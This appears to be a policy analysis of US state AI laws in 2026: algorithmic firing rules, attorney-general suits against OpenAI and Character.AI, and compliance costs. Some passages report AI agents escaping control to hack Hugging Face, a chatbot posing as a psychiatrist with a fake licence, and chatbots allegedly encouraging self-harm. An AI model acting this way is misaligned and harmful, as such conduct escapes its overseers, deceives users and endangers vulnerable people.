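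In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the experiment closest to employment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants. Participants picked white and non-white applicants about equally often when they had no AI recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

Real reviewers sometimes do better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. The staff, who also had their own information about each call, were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one.

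None of these studies tested managers who dismiss people, and managers who know the worker personally may resist bad advice more than students in a simulator did. But the call screeners had a second source of information, which SB 947 does not require. The independent investigation in the June version would have fitted the evidence better. Workload also matters. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when they have several tasks at once, but no state limits how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour.

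### What unions and employers say

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, summed up the bill's purpose as "that bosses should have souls". According to BenefitsPRO (2025), supporters of the 2025 bill pointed to about 550 "bossware" products, which monitor or manage workers. That number shows a large market, but not how often employers let the software decide whom to dismiss. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there are "literally no rules of the road" for managing workers by algorithm. Her claim overlooks the civil-rights regulations, but it is roughly right for software that treats workers badly without discriminating among them.

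Employers mainly object that the definition is too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained that SB 7 regulated "even low-risk applications", and the Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 947 too. SB 947 addresses much of this objection by dropping the notices that covered every tool and keeping the heavier duties for discipline and dismissal, which are not low-risk uses. SmarterArticles reports that Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer at Ogletree Deakins, told the Guardian it was unrealistic to make employers meet ten requirements for each tool. Her complaint is about cost, but an employer that already investigates before dismissing someone would have little to add except the notice.

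A union can waive SB 7's rules only in a contract that the employer agrees to and that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. In a letter, Republican state senator Steven Choi nevertheless called it unfair that unions could waive the rules while employers without a union could not (California State Senate, 2025).

Employers could make a better argument that software applies one rule to everyone, while a supervisor may dismiss people he dislikes. A human reviewer can bring that favouritism back. SB 947 partly guards against this, because the reviewer's job is to corroborate or reject the software's output, and discrimination law still applies to the reviewer.

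### Surveillance, layoffs and replacement

Newsom signed several other workplace laws in September. From 1 January 2027, AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. A call centre, for example, could no longer use software to detect irritation in its agents' voices. The law exempts tools that ensure safety. AB 1331 generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

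Other laws protect particular jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI and one that requires public school employees to be human. Another requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. These go further than SB 947, which regulates how an employer dismisses someone but lets the employer give the job to a machine.

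California already made employers give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Under SB 951, the notice must also include information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the job losses by replacing or automating the work. Connecticut's SB 5 also has a rule on notices of AI-related layoffs.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) says policymakers lack reliable data on when and where AI contributes to layoffs. The notices will fill only part of that gap, because employers judge whether AI caused the layoffs. The connection is hard to deny when a company buys a chatbot and closes its call centre in the same month, but a company that cuts 10% of its staff after a year of using AI can plausibly blame weak sales. Companies may also exaggerate the role of AI to impress investors. The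 bill also directs the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring, because a firm that stops recruiting junior staff does not have to send a layoff notice.

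## How state AI laws are enforced

Most of the new AI laws leave enforcement to the state, usually the attorney general, and give people no private right of action, meaning they cannot sue over violations themselves. California's No Robo Bosses Act, for example, does not let workers sue. Attorneys general filed at least twelve lawsuits against AI companies over their chatbots or models in 2026. All twelve appear to rely on older laws not written for AI.

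### Why attorneys general became the main enforcers

Leaving enforcement to the attorney general is often a compromise. Companies accept new duties more readily if class-action lawyers cannot enforce them, and consumer groups still get a public official who can. Connecticut's attorney general alone enforces most of SB 5. California's attorney general enforces the penalties in the state's frontier law, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog. The chatbot laws of California, Oregon and Washington, however, let users sue.

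State attorneys general could act before any of these statutes existed, because every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices that also covers false claims about chatbots. In February 2025 their national association published an analysis of how existing law applies to AI. It identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection statutes as the main tools, according to The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

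State attorneys general can also investigate together, with one office taking the lead, serving a single subpoena and pooling the evidence. A coalition served such a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June 2026. It has 42 members and is led by New York, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

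### From a complaint to a penalty

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires health-care providers, among other things, to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A case under the Act could arise, for example, if a Houston clinic had an AI system advise 200 patients on their recovery without telling them it was AI.

1. A patient complains through the attorney general's website.
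2. The attorney general sends the clinic a civil investigative demand, which compels it to hand over information before anyone has sued. The clinic may have to describe the system's purpose, data, known limits and safeguards.
3. If the attorney general finds a violation, he notifies the clinic, which then has a cure period of 60 days. It must fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies to prevent a repeat.
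4. If the clinic does all this, he cannot sue. If it doesn't, he can ask a court for $10,000 to $12,000 per violation.
5. The clinic settles or lets the court decide. If each patient counts as one violation, it could owe between $2 million and $2.4 million.

For a violation that a company cannot cure, the range is $80,000 to $200,000.

A cure period makes sense for a clinic that forgot to give a required notice, because patients gain more from a quick fix than from a fine. But it also means a company faces little penalty for a first violation. The company can ignore the law until the attorney general sends a letter, which may never happen if the office has few staff. Cure periods work poorly when the harm is irreversible, as when a chatbot encourages a suicide.

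Texas's older law on deceptive practices is tougher than its AI act. The attorney general normally has to contact the company only seven days before suing, and stopping the practice does not end the case. The AI act forbids systems that encourage self-harm, but only if the developer or deployer intended that effect, which is very hard to prove. When Texas sued OpenAI in October, its two counts came from the deceptive practices law and a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The state apparently did not use its AI act, although it was in force.

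### Florida's suit and the eight that followed

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to PPC Land, the complaint is more than 80 pages long and has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida says OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and child-friendly while knowing it was unsafe. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* notes that this money would go to the state, not to people the chatbot harmed.

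On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury.

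Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, citing conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or fed delusions. They also claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

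OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers, such as parental controls and break reminders. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. The complaints concern a minority of users in very long or very dark conversations, so those figures don't rebut them. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app.

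The states are copying a successful case against Meta. A New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million in other relief. The same month, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion.

These sums help explain why Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska relied on older laws even though all three had passed chatbot acts that spring. The new acts do not apply until July 2027, and they cap penalties at $500,000 per operator, while New Mexico's jury award was 750 times that amount.

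### Texas and California

Ken Paxton of Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. He is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court order that would bar minors from ChatGPT and require OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Paxton was running for the US Senate and filed the suit eleven days before the election. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, was a major backer of his campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The timing is a reason to be wary of Paxton's motives but has little bearing on the merits of his claims, which are similar to those nine other states had already made.

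California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of AI agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI later admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

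SB 53 did not cover the hack. The title page of Bonta's complaint instead cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct the community.

### Chatbot companies and letters

Pennsylvania's case involves a chatbot called Emilie on Character.AI, a service on which users create characters. Emilie's description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told the chatbot he felt sad and empty. The state alleges that Emilie offered to book an assessment, said it could judge whether medication might help and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number (Michigan Public, 2026).

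The State Board of Medicine, not the attorney general, filed this case on 1 May under the Medical Practice Act, as Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) explains. The state asked a court to order the conduct to stop immediately. Licensing law suits the facts well, because the state does not have to show that Emilie hurt anyone.

Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, had sued the same company in January over harm to minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that month over sexual images its Grok chatbot had made of real people without their consent, and he was still investigating in February, according to the blog The Criterion AI.

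Attorneys general also send joint letters, which cost less than lawsuits. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. In their letter (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. Iowa sued ten weeks later. Such a letter has no legal force, but a company that has received one will find it harder to tell a court that it did not know of the danger.

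### Old law and new law, counted

The table lists the state suits over chatbots and AI models described above.

| Filed in 2026 | State | Who sued | Defendant | Main laws used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kentucky | Republican attorney general | Character.AI | Consumer protection; privacy |
| 1 May | Pennsylvania | State Board of Medicine | Character.AI | Medical licensing |
| 1 June | Florida | Republican attorney general | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices; negligence; strict liability; fraud; nuisance |
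| 14 October | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Republican attorneys general | OpenAI | Consumer protection; in Montana also privacy |
| 14 October | Arizona | Democratic attorney general | OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| 23 October | Texas | Republican attorney general | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices; children's online safety |
| 16 November | California | Democratic attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair competition; nuisance |

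That makes thirteen suits. Eleven are against OpenAI, and Republicans brought ten. None seems to depend on a statute about AI. Thirteen is a minimum, because no public tracker lists such cases separately. The law firm Troutman (2026) expected about 130 state enforcement actions in 2026, up from 31 in 2022, but its tracker combines AI with privacy and data security. It also counts published guidance as enforcement.

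Most of the new statutes take effect in 2027, so states have had little chance to enforce them. The best-known allegation under one of them is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 in February. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance", and California has announced no case over the claim.

The older laws have not yet been shown to work against AI companies either. When California sued OpenAI, neither Boone nor Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, mentioned a ruling in any of the earlier suits.

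### Whether general law is enough

Opponents of AI-specific statutes say that states don't need them because fraud, negligence and discrimination are already illegal. Cases from 2026 partly support this argument. Pennsylvania took action against a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist without a chatbot-specific law, and California sued over a hack that its frontier AI law did not cover. General laws can also apply to hidden bias. In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The privacy group EPIC summed up the principle as "No law has an AI exemption", although it also opposes federal preemption.

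A deception case depends on what the company said. The eight states have a case because OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe. A company that promised less would be harder to sue, so relying on deception law alone gives companies a reason to say less about safety. The frontier laws partly solve this problem because they require large developers to publish a safety plan. Laws against unfair practices cover more conduct than deception laws, but judges have to decide case by case what is unfair.

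States can also use the new statutes to get information. Bonta complained that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, publicly available information and a few dozen redacted messages. If SB 53 had covered the hack, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days. The state would have had the basic facts in August without subpoenas, though probably not the internal records Bonta wants.

Older law also usually applies only after someone is hurt, and it is sometimes hard to extend to new problems. Nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could face the same objection.

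Companies have reason to doubt that general law would burden them less than AI-specific statutes. Texas wants an outside expert to approve OpenAI's new models. Some of the October suits would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No state legislature has required anything so strict. If a judge granted these requests, OpenAI would face stricter requirements than those in any of the three frontier laws, and its competitors would not. OpenAI says it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is a good argument for a statute.

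The suits also complicate the case for preemption. In March, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to leave their general laws in place. An injunction against training certain models, issued under a general law, would regulate AI development through a law the White House wants to preserve.

### Too few lawyers

Texas's petition puts OpenAI's value at over $1.4 trillion, while Florida's legal department planned to hire six people if Governor Ron DeSantis's chatbot bill passed. Attorneys general make up for some of this gap in resources by sharing work and hiring private firms. Florida's legal team includes three lawyers from Keller Postman, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

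Outside firms bring experience from the social media cases, but if a state pays them a share of what it wins, they will prefer rich defendants and large penalties. They would have little reason to pursue a small lender in Colorado that never sends its explanation letters, so the everyday duties in the new statutes may go unenforced. California, at least, is building its own expertise. Bonta told Reuters in February that he was setting up an AI "oversight, accountability and regulation program".

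Clear statutory duties take fewer experts to enforce. A junior lawyer can check whether a chatbot reminded a child every three hours that it is a machine. Proving that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous requires engineers and psychologists, and probably takes years.

### Private suits

The best argument for a private right of action is that a handful of state lawyers cannot take every good case. Private plaintiffs have often moved first. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI when the eight states sued, and it filed four more that day. Private plaintiffs can also win damages, which a civil penalty does not give them.

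Private plaintiffs also rely mostly on older law. They can still sue when a statute has no private right of action, but not simply because a company broke that statute. A mother in Idaho could sue for negligence over a chatbot that encouraged her son to hurt himself, but she would have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

Companies fear being sued over violations that hurt nobody, as has happened under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every fingerprint scan without proper consent was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. Legislators limited the damages the next year. A carelessly worded chatbot law could have the same result if each message counted as a separate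 violation, because a chatbot sends far more messages than a worker scans fingers.

That is mainly an argument against fixed damages for each violation. A state could let people sue only for harm they actually suffered. It could also rule out damages altogether, as SB 53 does for whistleblowers, who can win only court orders and legal fees. Private suits make the most sense where the victim knows about the injury, as a bereaved family does. They help less against biased lending or hiring software, because applicants seldom notice the bias. The attorney general is the better enforcer in those cases because that office can demand the records.

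In April, twenty-five states were considering laws that would expose AI companies to civil suits over chatbots, and three had passed such a law, according to *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026).

### Federal investigations of the same companies

The FTC is investigating some of the same conduct. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Most of the state laws that attorneys general are using are modeled on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so OpenAI may have to defend the same safety claims before the FTC and in eleven state courts.

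A federal settlement would not normally stop a state from suing under its own law. Florida and Texas can also seek civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, while the FTC generally cannot seek them for a first violation of that ban. If the FTC reached a weak settlement, OpenAI could still cite it to persuade state judges that further orders were unnecessary.

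## What differing state laws cost companies

A company that operates in several states has to find out what each one requires well before any attorney general sues it. Critics call these differing laws a "patchwork", a word that covers three problems. Two laws may contradict each other, so that obeying one means breaking the other. They may vary in strictness, so that a company can satisfy both by following the stricter one. Or they may duplicate each other and require the same information on different forms.

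Two states could both regulate the letters that companies send to rejected job applicants. If one state required the letter to name the maker of the screening software and the other forbade it, no single letter would be lawful in both. If one allowed 30 days to send the letter and the other allowed 45, a company could comply with both by sending every letter within 30 days. If both required a yearly count of these letters, the company would have to file twice.

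### Contradiction, variation and duplication in the 2026 laws

No two state AI laws seem to contradict each other so far. The closest case involves chatbots' memory of earlier conversations, which California's new law makes operators turn off by default for most minors. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, as Tobey and colleagues explain, want operators to step up their response when a user shows repeated signs of crisis, and a repeated sign is hard to notice without a record of earlier conversations. But an operator can keep a separate safety record that the chatbot never uses, and California already makes operators keep some crisis records for three years.

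Companies can usually give users in each state different settings, but they can't vary a model's training by state, so two conflicting rules on training would be much harder to comply with. The three frontier laws avoid this conflict because they share a template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that centre on the same kind of published safety plan.

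A conflict between a state and the federal government is more likely. Illinois holds employers liable if their hiring software has a discriminatory effect, so an employer may want the software's scores adjusted. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) explains that the Federal Trade Commission could call that adjustment deceptive under the theory in the December 2025 order. The employer could still obey both governments by telling applicants about the adjustment or dropping the tool.

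State laws differ much more often than they conflict. Connecticut requires chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine, and Colorado every three hours, so an hourly reminder satisfies both. But the strictest rule on each point comes from a different state. Colorado makes operators estimate every user's age, Oregon calls for clinical best practice after repeated talk of self-harm, and California limits minors to two hours a day by default. A company that applies the strictest rule on each point nationwide follows a combination that no legislature passed, and applies California's time limit to teenagers in Idaho.

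The laws also differ in whom they cover. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* criticizes states for defining AI differently. Under the chatbot laws, for example, the same assistant can be covered in one state but not in another. A company must either pay a lawyer to check each state's law or assume that every law applies.

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption, argued in April that the patchwork of state laws was largely a myth. Of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, Hayden found only 33, in 12 states, with specific rules for developers or deployers. Many of the others funded research or training. His count is a good answer to anyone who cites the number of bills introduced, but it is out of date because most of the chatbot laws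 came in 2026. It also doesn't measure cost, since one act like Colorado's may cost companies more than thirty narrow ones.

The clearest duplication is in the frontier laws, under which a company can have to send nearly identical reports about one serious incident to offices in California, New York and Illinois. States could reduce this duplication without Congress. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

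### California's official estimates

The most detailed official estimate is for California's privacy regulations, which cover automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its draft to cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and $1.0 billion a year after that. The agency then narrowed the rules, which cut its ten-year estimate from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

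Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, attributes about $2.0 billion of the first estimate's first-year cost to cybersecurity audits and $835 million to automated decisions. Most of the estimated cost therefore does not come from regulating AI.

The $835 million estimate was partly a guess. The state's economists assumed that a business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, which would cost $21,874 to $32,810. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rules. They also didn't know how many businesses used such software, so they averaged three scenarios in which 25%, 50% or all of them did.

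Rinehart thinks the state should have assumed that every business would comply, and he estimates that the rules on automated decisions would cost $31 billion to $49 billion over ten years. He seems to have made an arithmetic error by counting the ten years twice. Using the state's own assumptions, he gets $18 billion to $28 billion, but $835 million in the first year plus $125 million to $250 million a year for the next nine comes to between $2.0 billion and $3.1 billion.

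Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the same rules in the first year. Claude and Grok gave between 450 and 730 hours, and ChatGPT between 80 and 300. He admits that all of these estimates are "heroic", and the wide range mostly shows how uncertain the compliance time is.

In its final form, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives these costs per business:

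| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Small business | $6,058 to $38,225 | $16,377 |
| Typical business | $6,058 to $65,312 | $20,431 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the $4.8 billion total. If all 52,326 businesses paid even $16,377 a year for ten years, they would spend about $8.6 billion. The yearly figures are probably for a business that must meet every requirement, including the audits. The agency also puts the cost of an apparently less strict alternative at $7.8 billion, more than the rule it adopted, perhaps because it narrowed the rule without recalculating the alternatives. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin", and that criticism was right on these points.

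The agency expects benefits of $282 billion over ten years, far more than the costs. But that figure comes largely from a fall in crime expected from the audits and risk assessments, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. It gives very little information about the value of explaining a decision to a job applicant.

### Job losses that follow from assumptions

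Larger figures come from economic models. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group in Colorado, estimated that the state's 2024 act would leave it with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. Its economists assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors, including finance, housing and health care, and entered this into a commercial model of the state's economy. The institute did not name a funder for the study.

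California's estimate suggests that 1% is too high, though the institute called it "highly conservative". For a business that spends $28 million a year, 1% is $280,000, nearly fourteen times the $20,431 that California expected a typical business to pay each year for a broad set of duties. Also, about a third of the 40,000 jobs were in health care, which Colorado's replacement act mostly exempts.

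The US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns for preemption, then applied the method to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote on its behalf that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, and that a similar decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs. But the institute had taken the 1% figure from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and described it as an assumption. The Chamber's jobs estimate therefore rests on an assumption about the effect of an act that Colorado has since repealed.

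| Estimate | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| James Madison Institute, Florida | Productivity 1% lower | Economy $38 billion smaller |
| Common Sense Institute, Colorado | Production costs 1% higher in six sectors | About 40,000 jobs lost |
| Common Sense Institute, Colorado | Technology sector's contribution to growth cut by 40% | Up to 30,359 jobs lost |
| Common Sense Institute, Colorado | Spending on personnel technology 10% higher | 1,480 jobs lost |
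| Crenshaw and Richards, United States | Small firms' AI investment 0.17% slower | 92,000 jobs lost |
| Crenshaw and Richards, United States | Productivity 1% lower | Up to 713,000 jobs lost |

The Common Sense Institute at least based its 40% assumption on data, from a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman of venture capital deals after the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. The institute reports that the study found the average deal raised 39.6% less. It then assumed a similar cut in the growth that Colorado gets from its whole technology sector, but the study of venture deals doesn't support that assumption.

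The European research is the best evidence that privacy rules can hurt young companies. But the GDPR is one law for the whole European Union, so the research measures the cost of strict rules, not of differing ones. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system, but that figure also measures the cost of strict rules. This evidence suggests that a strict national standard could also be expensive. Measuring the cost of variation would require comparing companies under several differing laws with similar companies under one equally strict law, which none of these studies did.

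Surveys measure worry more than cost. In a Chamber survey, 65% of small businesses were concerned about lawsuits and compliance costs under differing state laws, up 14 percentage points from 2024, the news site CIO Dive reported. The question covered privacy and technology laws as well as AI laws. A third said they would use AI less under rules like those in Colorado and California, but people are often poor at predicting how they will react to rules they haven't seen.

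### Large developers, mid-sized deployers and start-ups

The largest developers can most easily afford to comply with the state laws. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier law in 2025, it wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed. An earlier federal proposal gives a rough idea of the cost of reporting. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department estimated that quarterly reports on advanced models would take up to fifteen companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low, and Rinehart cites one executive's estimate of up to $815,500 a year per company. Even that is under 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the state laws apply in full to a developer. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which will add to the cost.

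Mid-sized deployers probably carry most of the burden. They are large enough to be covered by California's privacy rules but too small to have a team of lawyers in every state. Most also buy their AI tools from vendors, so they depend on the vendors' documents to write their own notices.

The industry's case centres on start-ups. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, argues that differing laws protect the largest companies, whose compliance departments "dwarf entire startups". Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A yearly bill of $16,377 is 1.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 million and 0.016% for one that takes in $100 million. But many of the laws spare small companies. The start-up group Engine told S&P Global that the audits and transparency rules in New York's frontier law would make it harder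 for start-ups to build AI products. The final act does not require audits, and its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

The Chamber makes a similar mistake about California. Crenshaw and Richards imagine a local coffee shop that hesitates to expand across state lines because of a compliance bill of nearly $16,000 a year. But California's privacy rules apply only to businesses above thresholds such as $28 million in revenue, which very few coffee shops reach. Colorado's 2026 act is a better example for the industry because it has no exemption for small companies, so a three-person firm that screens tenants with software must give the same notices as a national bank.

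### How companies planned under threat of preemption

When a state law is in force and a federal agency has threatened it, a company can comply, sue, withdraw the product or wait. Lawyers mostly advised clients to comply, since the order had not repealed any state laws. Four days after the signing, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised clients to "stay the course", and in February three lawyers at Steptoe repeated that advice in Bloomberg Government's *How to Navigate President Trump's Curbs on State AI Regulations* (2026).

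Anthropic publicly set out how it would comply with California's frontier law on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had supported the law and already did most of what it required, so its choice to comply is weak evidence of how companies would respond to an expensive duty they dislike.

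Timothy Shields, a lawyer who advises companies on data privacy, told Leader's Edge (2025) that differing rules compel many companies to "grudgingly accommodate the rules of the most restrictive state". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that frontier developers will do the same.

xAI chose to sue, which the Steptoe lawyers also recommended as a tool for companies that object to a state law. It obtained a pause in Colorado, but it had to obey the California and Minnesota laws while it appealed.

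Clear cases of a company withdrawing an AI feature from a single state in 2026 are hard to find. In 2022 Meta turned off some face filters in Texas and Illinois over biometric privacy laws. Character.AI's ban on users under 18 followed lawsuits rather than a particular state's statute, and it applied everywhere. Withdrawing a face filter makes sense because a company can easily do without it, but few companies would stop serving customers in California to avoid sending notices.

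It is hard to tell how many companies put off spending on compliance, because they rarely announce it. Schmidt warned in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that companies might hesitate to invest in systems that a court or federal agency could soon make irrelevant. In Colorado, companies that did not prepare impact assessments in 2025 for the 2024 act lost nothing by waiting, because the state no longer requires them. That change came from the state legislature, not the federal government. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that several other states have scaled back or blocked AI legislation, including Utah, which narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025.

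Changes to state AI laws also cost companies money, which the word "patchwork" tends to obscure. A single state that rewrites its law twice can waste more of a company's money than two states with different but stable laws.

### One firm in five states

Harrow, an invented furniture retailer, has 400 staff and takes in $60 million a year. It hires and sells in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas. Its hiring tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, and recruiters reject anyone below 50 without opening the file. Its chatbot answers questions about deliveries and returns. The table shows Harrow's main duties under the five states' AI rules once all the rules already passed have taken effect.

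| Duty | California | Colorado | Connecticut | Illinois | Texas | Can one programme satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice of the hiring tool | Before use | Before use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with one notice |
| Explain a rejection | On request | Within 30 days | No | No | No | Yes, with Colorado's letter plus California's details on request |
| Offer a human review | Opt-out or appeal, in many cases | If commercially reasonable | No | No | No | Yes, if every applicant may appeal |
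| Avoid discrimination by software | Yes; testing counts as evidence | Under general law | Under general law | Yes, even if unintended | Yes, if intended | Yes, by testing for unequal results |
| Assess risks in writing | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, with California's assessment |
| Report to the state on assessments | Yearly from April 2028 | No | No | No | No | No, a separate filing |
| Provide a human instead of the chatbot | Within 15 minutes of a request | No | No | No | No | Yes, but staffing costs more |

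One programme could satisfy six of the seven duties, and none of the duties in the table conflict. The chatbot adds little to them, because Tobey and colleagues found that every companion-chatbot law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes. But Harrow should limit the chatbot to deliveries and returns, because Colorado's act would probably apply if it also decided who could buy a sofa on credit.

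For some duties, applying the strictest state's rule everywhere would cost little. Suppose Harrow rejects 3,000 applicants a year in Connecticut, Illinois and Texas, which don't require a review, and 2% of those applicants ask for one. If each review takes half an hour, the 60 reviews would take 30 hours. At $42.67 an hour, the wage that California's economists used for compliance officers, they would cost about $1,280.

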